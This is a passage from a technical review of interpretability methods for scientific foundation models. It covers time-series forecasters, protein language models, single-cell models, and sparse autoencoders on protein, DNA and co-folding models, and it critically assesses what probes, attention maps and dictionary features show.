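A weak response could mean that the later layers cannot turn the hidden state into the right forecast. It could also mean that they can, but changing the input doesn't change the hidden state in the way required. *Causal geometry* is Yang and colleagues' method for telling these explanations apart.

They computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each forecast step changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. They used it to solve for a small edit to the hidden state that should produce the reference change, then applied the edit in the full network. The edit worked in all 63 combinations, with a median gain of 1.00. They then compared it with the change in hidden state that the second history had caused. The two were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine of 0.028 (1 would mean the same direction). About 99.6% of the change caused by the input lay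 in directions that have no first-order effect on the forecast.

These figures are less surprising given the sizes of the hidden state and the forecast. In Chronos-2, the edited state has 18 positions of 768 numbers each, or 13,824 in total, while the forecast has 16. At most 16 independent directions in the state can affect the forecast to first order, so a random change would put about 99.9% of its energy into directions that don't. A small cosine is likely for the same reason. The median gain of the input-induced change, passed through the Jacobian, was only 0.28, which is more informative. It means that the input does change the hidden state, but too little of that change has the right effect on the forecast.

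The successful edits are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Yang and colleagues computed them from the correct answer. An edit can adjust thousands of numbers and has to match only 16, so one probably exists for almost any small change in the forecast. The edits show that the later layers can produce the right response, but not that the model has a mechanism that normally produces it.

Each input needed its own edit, but a median of 16 shared directions was enough to keep 90% of the gain. This compact structure is mostly a general property of how hidden states control forecasts, and it is not evidence of a dedicated control for slope or frequency. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the targets, so that each input's edit aimed at the reference change of a different input under the same law. The median stayed at 16, and the shuffled and correct targets needed the same number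 of directions in 51 of the 63 combinations. Yang and colleagues therefore use "causal" only for the effect of an edit and do not claim that the network naturally uses those directions.

They also trained a linear readout to predict the required edit from the original hidden state alone. These predicted edits had a median gain of 0.58, compared with 0.23 for applying one average direction to every input. The hidden state therefore contains some of the information needed to correct the forecast. But in a smaller test, the gain fell to 0.16 when the parameter lay outside the range used to fit the readout.

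### Objections to the test

Because artificial series may be unlike anything in the training data, Yang and colleagues added trends and sine waves to real records of electrical transformer temperatures, electricity use and weather. Accessibility stayed high, with a median probe correlation of 0.94, but the response depended heavily on the record. On the transformer data, the gain for added trends was −1.40 for the faintest and −0.62 for the strongest. For the strongest trends, the gain was 0.89 on the electricity data and 0.71 on the weather data. The gap between accessibility and response therefore also appears with real backgrounds, but the gain on one background is a poor guide to the gain on another. The gain is also calculated on the assumption that the added trend should continue, whereas a sensible forecaster might expect a faint trend in a real record to end.

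Another objection is that a finite, noisy history limits any forecaster. This limit explains almost none of the shortfall for slope, where the reference forecaster's gain was 0.995. For other parameters, dividing a model's gain by the reference gain corrects for much of the limit, but the reference forecaster had information that the models lacked. Yang and colleagues recomputed the reference gain for five parameters without most of that information. It barely changed for three, but for pulse width it fell from 0.983 to 0.768, which would raise Chronos-2's response from 0.62 to about 0.79. Some of the shortfall on pulses was therefore unavoidable, although the other eight models would still score below 0.6.

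Poor forecasting does not fully explain the weak responses either. In the 49 combinations where the model's ordinary forecasts beat a simple baseline on validation data, the median gain was 0.64, higher than in the full set, but five gains were still negative.

### What-if questions with a hidden cause

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, found a similar gap in forecasting models that accept planned future values of a second series. A shop might enter two price schedules and treat the difference between the sales forecasts as the effect of price. That estimate is wrong if a third factor, such as a holiday, has been raising both prices and sales.

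Bai simulated some histories in which a third variable drove both series, and others in which the controlled series varied at random. The true effect was the same in both kinds of history, so a model that isolated it would predict the same effect in both. Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 with its add-on for second series each predicted different effects for the two kinds, because they mixed the effect with the association between the series. Yet linear probes on Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 distinguished the two kinds of history with 94–96% accuracy and recovered the true effect with an R² of 0.7–0.9.

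In some of these simulations, no method could have found the true effect from the data supplied. Bai therefore gave the models the third variable's future values, which let ordinary least squares remove the bias completely. Chronos-2's gap between the two answers fell only to 58% of its earlier size, and TiRex-2's did not shrink at all, so both models failed to use information they had been given. Minutes of further training on 3,000 simulated series partly corrected this, cutting the gap by up to 83%. A probe can therefore reveal information that a model could easily learn to use, even if it does not yet use it in its forecasts.

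### Inductive-bias probes

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how networks learn new tasks from very little data. Its method, the *inductive-bias probe*, starts from a hypothesis about the state underlying the data. For planets, the state in Newtonian mechanics consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers create many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. If the network's learning follows the hypothesised state, inputs should receive similar predictions when their states are similar, but not when their states differ. An ordinary probe cannot show which of several readable quantities the network relies on.

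Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 100 datasets, which had 100 examples each. The labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

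They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true state to a simple nearest-neighbour method, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered F ∝ m₁m₂/r² all five times. A network retrained on two-body systems, with masses drawn from the same range, did no better than the original network.

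The right linear probes read the board almost perfectly in Othello models, which makes the game a useful comparison. Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello transformer, whose top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained network scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62 and the untrained network scored 0.84. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves, and its training task did not require it to tell such boards apart. Still, pretraining had taught it something useful about the board. When fine-tuned to say which colour had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without pretraining.

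Failing an inductive-bias probe doesn't prove that a network ignores the state in its original task, since fine-tuning on 100 examples may exploit some other pattern. The network may also rely on a different but valid description of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on planetary positions. When the networks were given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the geometry of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. With only two past positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks with more history also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy would do little to favour Newton's description over Kepler's.

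Liu and colleagues also blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, which split each coordinate into 7,000 bins. As in Chronos, the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and a linear probe on the learned bin vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. This is a plausible explanation for why the network failed to learn the force law. But Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which show that force or ellipse geometry can be read from the networks, but not that the networks use it to make predictions.

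### From "the probe finds it" to "the model acts on it"

Yang and colleagues tested whether a direction that probes can read also controls the forecast. In 16 combinations, they edited hidden states along directions derived from the probes. The median gain was 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the edits that their separate readout predicted. A probe only needs a direction that varies with the parameter, whereas an edit, including concept steering in time-series models, has to follow one of the few directions that later layers turn into a different forecast.

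Even a complete description of a model's hidden states might not be enough to determine what the model does with them. TimesFM 2.5 has two output heads that take the same hidden states as input, one trained to predict the median and the other the mean. Any probe on the shared layers gives the same result for both heads, yet their trend gains were 0.92 and 0.65. To support a claim about behaviour, researchers have to change the relevant property of the input and measure the output that people will use.

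Low accessibility also doesn't reliably show that a forecast ignores a property. TimesFM 3 had the best trend response of the nine models but by far the lowest accessibility for slope, at 0.37. When a trend is steep, its software subtracts the trend before the data reach the transformer and adds it back to the forecast, so the slope affects the forecast without passing through the hidden states that the probe reads. When Yang and colleagues switched off this step, accessibility rose to at least 0.998.

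## Attention maps as evidence of biological knowledge

Many of the facts biologists want from a model are relations between two things, such as whether two amino acids touch in the folded protein or whether one gene regulates another. An attention head computes a weight for every pair of positions. For a protein of 300 amino acids, these weights form a 300 by 300 table called an *attention map*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and each row adds up to 1. Researchers can compare this table directly with a table of measured relations.

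### Contacts in folded proteins

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) brought this method from language models to proteins in *BERTology Meets Biology*. They counted two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein and at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they calculated what share of the pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 were in contact.

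Only 1.3% of all pairs in the data are contacts, so picking pairs at random would score about that. The best head in each of five protein models scored between 44.5% and 63.2%, although none of the models was trained on structural data. Choosing the best of several hundred heads inflates these figures a little, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large. Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and also compared the results with shuffled attention weights.

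Binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules, showed a similar pattern. They make up 4.8% of positions, yet in four of the five models the best heads directed roughly half of their strong attention to them. In the fifth model, the best head reached only 15.1%. This is weaker evidence than the contact result because a binding site is a property of one position, not of a pair, so a head that always attends to one kind of amino acid would score well if that kind is common in binding sites. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, one of the models did have a head that gave that amino acid more than a quarter of its attention.

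In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) turned attention maps into a contact predictor. They made each map symmetrical, since contact has no direction, and subtracted the background level of each row and column. A logistic regression weighted the heads and gave each pair of positions a probability of contact. They fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842. For a protein of length L, they checked the L highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart. With ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, 41.1% of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 39.3% for Gremlin, a standard method that compares many related proteins. A regression fitted on a single protein reached 39.2%, so the contact information must come almost entirely from pretraining.

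### What the protein models learned

Gremlin relies on *coevolution*. If a mutation at one position weakens the contact between two amino acids, a mutation at the other position can restore it, so the two positions tend to change together over many generations. A network can therefore predict a hidden amino acid better if it uses information about the positions that amino acid touches.

An attention map does not show whether the prediction depends on these pairs. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) measured this dependence directly by replacing each amino acid with every alternative and recording how ESM-2's predictions changed at all other positions, a method called the categorical Jacobian. Of the L/2 long-range pairs with the strongest effects, 80% were contacts. *Protein contacts are already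 in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) then showed that averaging ten attention heads, chosen using ten labelled proteins, recovers contacts at least as well as the categorical Jacobian in all but the smallest ESM-2 model. The contacts visible in attention are therefore also pairs on which the output depends, although this doesn't prove that the effect passes through those ten heads.

Thorstenson also found that earlier scores were probably too high. The test used 29 proteins that were published after ESM-2's training data and had no close relatives in a current protein database. Of the pairs picked by the ten-head average, 46% were contacts, compared with 37% for the categorical Jacobian. These scores are 30 to 36 points lower than on the usual benchmark. The new proteins may be harder, but some of the drop probably occurs because the usual benchmark includes proteins similar to those in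 the training data. The method also failed on two models that read proteins in one direction. The best head in the larger one scored 19%, compared with 68% in ESM-2 on the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They hid everything except two short segments that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed the amino acids around them. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and fully present with 14. Sudden jumps like this were common. ESM-2 seems to predict contacts by recognising pairs of short motifs that occurred together in its training data, rather than by working out the fold from physics.

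A test by Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, fits this account. They renamed the amino acids by a fixed rule throughout a protein family, such as by writing every leucine as a lysine and every lysine as a proline. The same positions still vary together, so a classical coevolution method returns the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of the contacts it had originally predicted when they renamed all 20 amino acids at random, but 65.5% when they swapped only chemically similar ones. The contact predictor built on ESM-2's attention maps kept 2.8% under random renaming and 79.3% under the chemically similar swaps.

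Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a model computes them from coevolution. For ESM-2, their test rules out calculating covariation from the input, which was already impossible because the model receives a single sequence. Any coevolutionary statistics must be stored in its weights under the usual amino-acid letters, so it can't apply them when the letters are changed. The test is fairer for MSA Transformer, which receives a set of related sequences and could calculate covariation from them. It kept only 14.7% of its contacts.

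### Regulation between genes

In single-cell models, the relation of interest is usually regulation. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. The scGPT and Geneformer papers both presented attention as a way to map these links. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. For every pair of genes, Kendiukhov averaged the attention from one to the other over the heads in a layer and over many cells. This average is the pair's *edge score*, a proposed measure of how strong the link is.

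One set of analyses compared edge scores with TRRUST, a database of experimentally supported regulatory pairs. Attention in Geneformer was organised by layer. Known protein–protein interactions were easiest to recover from the first layer (ROC-AUC 0.64), and regulatory pairs from late in the network (0.75).

Late-layer attention kept 97% of its regulatory signal after Kendiukhov controlled for co-expression, the tendency of two genes' levels to rise and fall together across cells. But on data from K562, a leukaemia cell line, attention lost about 76% of its signal after a control for properties of the individual genes, such as average expression. So the edge scores capture more than co-expression, but they partly reflect which genes are highly expressed or variable. The title of an earlier preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention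 Captures Co-Expression*, fits the 97% figure poorly. The published version dropped that title and reports that attention recovers some known regulatory pairs.

The other main test used CRISPR experiments, in which researchers turn down one gene and measure which others change. Kendiukhov compared the edge scores, as predictors of the changed genes, with three properties of each gene that require no neural network: its average expression, its variance, and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which no copies were detected). The table gives ROC-AUCs for K562 and for RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

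| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Co-expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562, each of the three gene properties scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on its own. A gene's variance before the experiment is the same whichever gene the researchers turn down, so ranking genes by variance gives essentially the same prediction for every experiment. This ranking still beats attention because the score depends more on how easily a gene changes, or how easily its changes are detected, than on which genes regulate which. Attention's lower score therefore doesn't show that it lacks regulatory information.

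The last row is better evidence, because it shows that attention adds nothing beyond the gene properties. The K562 comparison covers 559,720 gene pairs, enough to detect an improvement of 0.005. In RPE1, attention clearly beat co-expression, but its score fell to 0.568 when Kendiukhov compared only genes with similar properties.

Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known network to check that the method could detect regulation at all. Adding edge scores raised the ROC-AUC by 0.45 to 0.52. However, the simulation rescaled every gene so that variance carried no information, which left edge scores far more room to help than they have in real data. The method could still miss a weak regulatory signal in the real experiments.

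### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recovered TRRUST pairs, then switched off the best ones. Without the top 50, the K562 score was 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network, with no distinct set of regulatory heads.

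The Geneformer result is weaker than it looks. The score comes from the attention maps, not from Geneformer's own predictions, and its value before anything was removed matches the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov read it from that layer, removing anything after that layer's attention could not have changed it. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. Many of the top-ranked heads are probably in late layers too, since regulatory pairs were easiest to recover there. These heads clearly do affect Geneformer's output, since removing top-ranked heads changed it 23 times as much as removing random ones.

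The scGPT experiment is more informative because removing heads did have an effect. Removing the top 20 supposed regulatory heads lowered scores by 0.039 to 0.101, depending on the tissue, while removing 20 random heads lowered them by 0.063 to 0.077 on average. The supposed regulatory heads therefore matter no more than others. A companion study of the same two models, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), found little regulatory logic in their hidden states either.

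### Why contacts are easier than regulation

A regulator and its targets often rise and fall together, but so do genes that share a regulator or are active in the same type of cell. Pretraining doesn't penalise a network for confusing these cases. Any gene that varies with the hidden gene helps predict it, and a regulator and its target can each help predict the other. The network can therefore do well in training without learning what would happen if someone turned a gene down.

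Proteins pose a similar problem, because two positions that don't touch may still vary together if both touch a third. Classical methods can largely remove such indirect links by fitting all pairs at once, because the sequence contains every position that matters to the fit. But single-cell data lack many of the relevant causes. For example, RNA counts don't show whether a transcription factor is active.

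Contacts are also easier to check than regulation, which has a direction, unlike a contact, and can differ between cell types. A solved structure shows all the contacts in that structure, but TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real regulatory pairs, so a correct prediction may count as an error.

### Attribution as an alternative

Language researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that very different attention weights often gave the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this doesn't make the original weights uninformative, and that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. The protein contact results mostly avoid this dispute, since they only require the maps to contain information about contacts. Using attention to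 identify the genes behind a prediction is riskier. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* used a small attention network on blood samples and found that genes that received more attention tended to matter less to the output (correlations as low as −0.57).

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from one output, such as a classifier's score for "B cell", and works backwards through the whole network. At each layer, the method divides the score among the numbers that contributed to it, until every input gene has a share. The share is positive if the gene supported the prediction and negative if it counted against it. An attention map, by contrast, is the same whichever output a researcher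 wants to explain, and it covers only one step of the computation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied this method to linear probes that identify cell types from the hidden states of scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a family of language models adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names. The relevance scores identified established marker genes much better than expression levels did. For 22 blood cell subtypes, the scores also matched known markers better when the prediction was correct, so a poor match could signal an error.

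Regulatory links remained difficult to recover. To test this against known links, the researchers simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully specified regulatory network, then trained a version of scGPT with an added network for predicting the effects of perturbations. Relevance scores for the perturbation input recovered the true links about as well as the model's predicted expression changes, which can be read without interpretability tools. The scores were more useful for judging the predictions, which tended to be better when a larger share of relevance went to the perturbation input (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.67 after adjusting for simple features of the output).

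In real cells, most of the regulatory network is unknown. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imitated this by revealing only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets of each perturbed gene. None of the methods then matched the true network significantly better than random networks in which every gene kept its number of links. The relevance scores favoured genes that respond strongly, whether or not the perturbed gene regulates them directly.

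## Sparse autoencoders on protein, DNA and single-cell models

Probes need a concept that someone has already defined and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's hidden states without labels. Researchers then try to work out what each direction corresponds to. This is appealing in biology because many of the patterns in proteins and genomes probably have no name yet. However, the results are harder to judge, because a dictionary with thousands of entries is likely to contain some that look meaningful whatever the network has learned.

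### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

The encoder turns a hidden state *x* into a list of activations *z*, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder turns the activations back into an approximation of the hidden state, x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂))

x̂ = W₂z + b₃

For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, much as a linear probe does. TopK keeps the K largest sums and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative ones to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activations. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² over millions of hidden states. An alternative version drops TopK and penalises large activations instead, with the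 loss

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a glycine in collagen has the hidden state (2, 0.6, 0.8). The dictionary has five features, the biases are zero, the encoder and decoder share weights, and K is 2.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| glycine | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
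| zinc binding | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| helix | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| membrane | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.72 | 0 |
| collagen repeat | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), which equals the original hidden state. But 2 × glycine + 0.6 × zinc binding + 0.8 × helix gives the same hidden state. The SAE is trained to favor the first description only because it uses two features instead of three. If the network's later layers responded to the zinc and helix directions, the SAE would give a neat but wrong account of what those layers use. Researchers add the names in the table afterwards, by looking at what the inputs that activate a feature have in common.

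### InterPLM

In *InterPLM*, later published in *Nature Methods*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied SAEs to the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and hidden states of 320 numbers. For each layer, they trained an SAE with a sparsity penalty and 10,240 features on hidden states from 5 million protein sequences.

They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by curators. The concepts include binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, which are stretches of protein that fold and work as a unit. For each pair of feature and concept, they counted the feature as "on" wherever its activation exceeded a threshold, and calculated an F1 score from precision and recall.

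Recall per amino acid works badly for features that mark only part of a domain. One feature was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test data, but its recall was only 0.011 because the annotation covers hundreds of amino acids per domain. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the feature's recall to 1. They still calculated precision per amino acid. This correction is sensible, but it lets a feature match a domain without marking where the domain begins and ends.

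In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept with an F1 above 0.5, both on the proteins used to choose the feature-concept pairs and on held-out proteins. At most 46 individual entries of the hidden state per layer, which Simon and Zou call neurons, met the same standard. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The match rate is 14% for neurons and 25% for features. The procedure also favoured the features. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that best matched the annotations on part of the data. They also counted a neuron as "on" only when its value was high, so a neuron that marked a concept with unusually low values would not have matched.

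The gap, which Simon and Zou consider strong evidence of superposition, shows that ESM-2 rarely assigns a concept to a single entry of its hidden state. That could happen without superposition, because 143 concepts can each have their own perpendicular direction in a 320-dimensional space, and those directions need not line up with the entries. A linear probe for each concept would have been a more informative comparison than single neurons, because a probe can use any direction.

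Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect ESM-2's predictions. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features were active on glycines in such repeats. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, and increased one of these features at the glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. Increasing features that responded to glycines regardless of repeats changed the prediction only at the edited position. This is good evidence that the features active on repeats help ESM-2 predict them. It is also a very easy case to test, because the result can be read from a single amino acid's probability. Simon and Zou note that more complex concepts are harder to test.

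### Features from untrained networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. To score a feature, they had another language model write an explanation of it, then use that explanation to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a set of examples.

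On the largest Pythia model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random networks scored about the same. The scores fell close to chance only when they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector. So a high score can reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Most words are rare, and a random network preserves this sparse pattern in its hidden states, where an SAE can find it.

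In the random networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained network they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference because a feature that is active on the word *the*, for example, is easy to explain accurately and so scores well.

Proteins allow a stricter test because no single amino acid marks a zinc finger or a kinase domain. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. These SAEs had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, but none that matched the more complex Swiss-Prot concepts. The biological features in InterPLM therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned. Heap and colleagues mention a similar result for chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

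However, this control covers only a very small network, with 8 million parameters. In the text experiments, the gap between the scores of trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, so the control may not hold for a protein model with billions of parameters.

### Known and unknown biology

Another weakness of matching features to annotations is that it rewards rediscovering known biology. Less than 20% of InterPLM's features across the six layers match Swiss-Prot concepts. The rest count as failures under the match score, including any that capture biology not yet named. Annotations are also scarce for some kinds of pattern. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms listed only about 350 motifs in 2025.

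Simon and Zou looked at some of the apparent errors. One feature was active at a conserved position in Nudix motifs, including in a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having the motif. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains it. Finding the missing label is useful for cleaning up databases, but it is still a rediscovery of something already known. Another feature suggested unlabelled binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, which would be a new finding if experiments confirmed them.

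They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features and then use each description to predict how strongly the feature would activate in other proteins. The predictions correlated well with the real values (median 0.72). However, Claude also received database information about each protein and predicted only the feature's highest activation in it, so it could have done well by recognising the protein's family without knowing which amino acids activated the feature.

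Many SAE features seem to be specific to one protein family. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained SAEs on ESM-2 and found both family-specific and generic features. A family-specific feature may reflect a shared mechanism or only shared ancestry. They also fitted linear probes to the features to predict a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell. Some of the most predictive features corresponded to known causes, and they propose the unexplained ones as hypotheses for biologists.

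Laboratory measurements can test such hypotheses without relying on annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments that measure how much each mutation damages a protein. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a feature below its normal activation at more positions. The SAE had no access to these measurements, although ESM-2's own predictions are already good at identifying harmful mutations. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with high melting temperatures in nanobodies, a type of small antibody. Some corresponded to known stabilising structures, such as disulfide bonds, and others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Interpreting the features still took a lot of manual analysis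 by experts.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best used to search for unknown concepts, and that simpler methods often work better for known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers did no better with SAE features than with the original hidden states. This is unsurprising, because an SAE only approximates the hidden state and can't add information. If Peng and colleagues are right, checking SAE features against known annotations tests SAEs on the task where biologists need them least.

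Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, observe that a single SAE feature often mixes several biological concepts. Their method builds known concepts into the dictionary by reserving some features for annotated concepts and training them on the labels, while leaving the others free. The reserved features match the annotations better, but because they were trained on those annotations, their match scores aren't evidence of how the network organises its knowledge.

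### A labelled dictionary for ESM-C

In 2026, the developers of ESM-C released a much larger model together with a ready-made dictionary. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, describe it as an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter version. Exactly 64 features are active for each amino acid. GPT-5 agents described all the features and sorted them into categories, including 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 ligand-binding sites and 1,189 catalytic functions. The developers also published the activations for 6.8 billion proteins, so researchers can search them without running the model.

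A language model can write a plausible description of almost any feature, so having descriptions for all 16,384 features is little evidence of how many can be accurately described. The descriptions are best used as search terms for finding features, and their accuracy still needs to be checked.

Hu and colleagues used the dictionary to classify microbial enzymes into 161 types. They fitted a logistic regression to each enzyme's 64 strongest features, and it classified 78.9% of the test enzymes correctly. The same method applied to strings of three amino acids reached 57.3%. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding related sequences, reached 80.5%. It found no match for 12.6% of the enzymes, but was right about 92% of the time when it did find one. Adding the strength of each feature's activation raised the SAE classifier's accuracy to 85.6%.

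The features are therefore most useful for enzymes without recognisable relatives. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues held out a whole type of enzyme and predicted only which of seven broad classes it belonged to. Predictions from the features were right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the three-letter strings. The comparison doesn't include a probe on ESM-C's hidden states, so it can't show whether the dictionary improved the predictions or whether the hidden states alone would have done as well.

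The descriptions of the most informative features make chemical sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds using water, the top feature's description refers to the catalytic site that many of them share. But this feature alone removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about an enzyme's class. The prediction combines many features, so the top feature's description explains only a small part of it.

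### Pairs of positions in folding models

Boltz-2 is a co-folding model, which means it predicts the joint structure of several molecules, such as a protein and a drug. It has a hidden state for each token and another for each pair of tokens, so an input of 300 tokens has 90,000 pair states. An ordinary SAE on the pair states would produce activations for all 90,000, which would be very hard to interpret.

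Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, avoid this by giving features only to individual tokens. They first use a form of singular value decomposition (SVD), a method that finds the main directions of variation in a table, to summarise how each token behaves across all its pairs. The encoder combines this summary with the token's own hidden state to compute its activations *h*. The decoder then has to reconstruct both kinds of hidden state. For a pair (*i*, *j*), it computes

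ẑ(i, j) = R h(i) + C h(j) + b

where *R* and *C* contain the directions that each feature adds when its token comes first or second in the pair.

This formula keeps the dictionary manageable, but it can't express everything about a pair. Suppose amino acid A touches B and C touches D, but A doesn't touch D and C doesn't touch B. The formula gives (A, B) and (C, D) the same total as (A, D) and (C, B), because both totals contain the same four contributions. A linear probe on the reconstructed pair states therefore can't identify both contacts without also flagging a false one. PairSAE can find amino acids that tend to take part in contacts, but its decoder loses information about which ones touch each other.

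Migliorini and colleagues compared the features with annotations from UniProt, the larger database that includes Swiss-Prot. At one layer, features matched 29.1% of the concepts when scored on every token, and 53.2% when a feature only had to find the concept somewhere in a complex. Single neurons from ESM-2 matched 0.8% and 19.7% by the same two measures. This comparison mixes the benefit of the SAE with any advantage of Boltz-2 over ESM-2. Using neurons from Boltz-2 instead would have isolated the benefit of the SAE.

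The features also predicted Boltz-2's estimates of how strongly a protein and a small molecule bind. A linear model using 291 of the 16,384 features explained 53% of the variance in these estimates on a separate set of complexes. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecules, for which few annotations exist. Using Boltz-2's estimates rather than measured binding is appropriate for explaining the model. Migliorini and colleagues did not edit any features, so the features may correlate with the estimates without affecting them.

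### DNA: a virus feature and its limits

In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) report features in Evo 2 associated with transcription factor binding sites, elements of protein structure, and the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA and the parts they cut out). The protein structure features are striking because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. Other features respond to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA.

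*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the feature was active almost only inside prophages. In others, it was noisy or active in the wrong places, so a figure showing one genome where it worked well would overstate its reliability.

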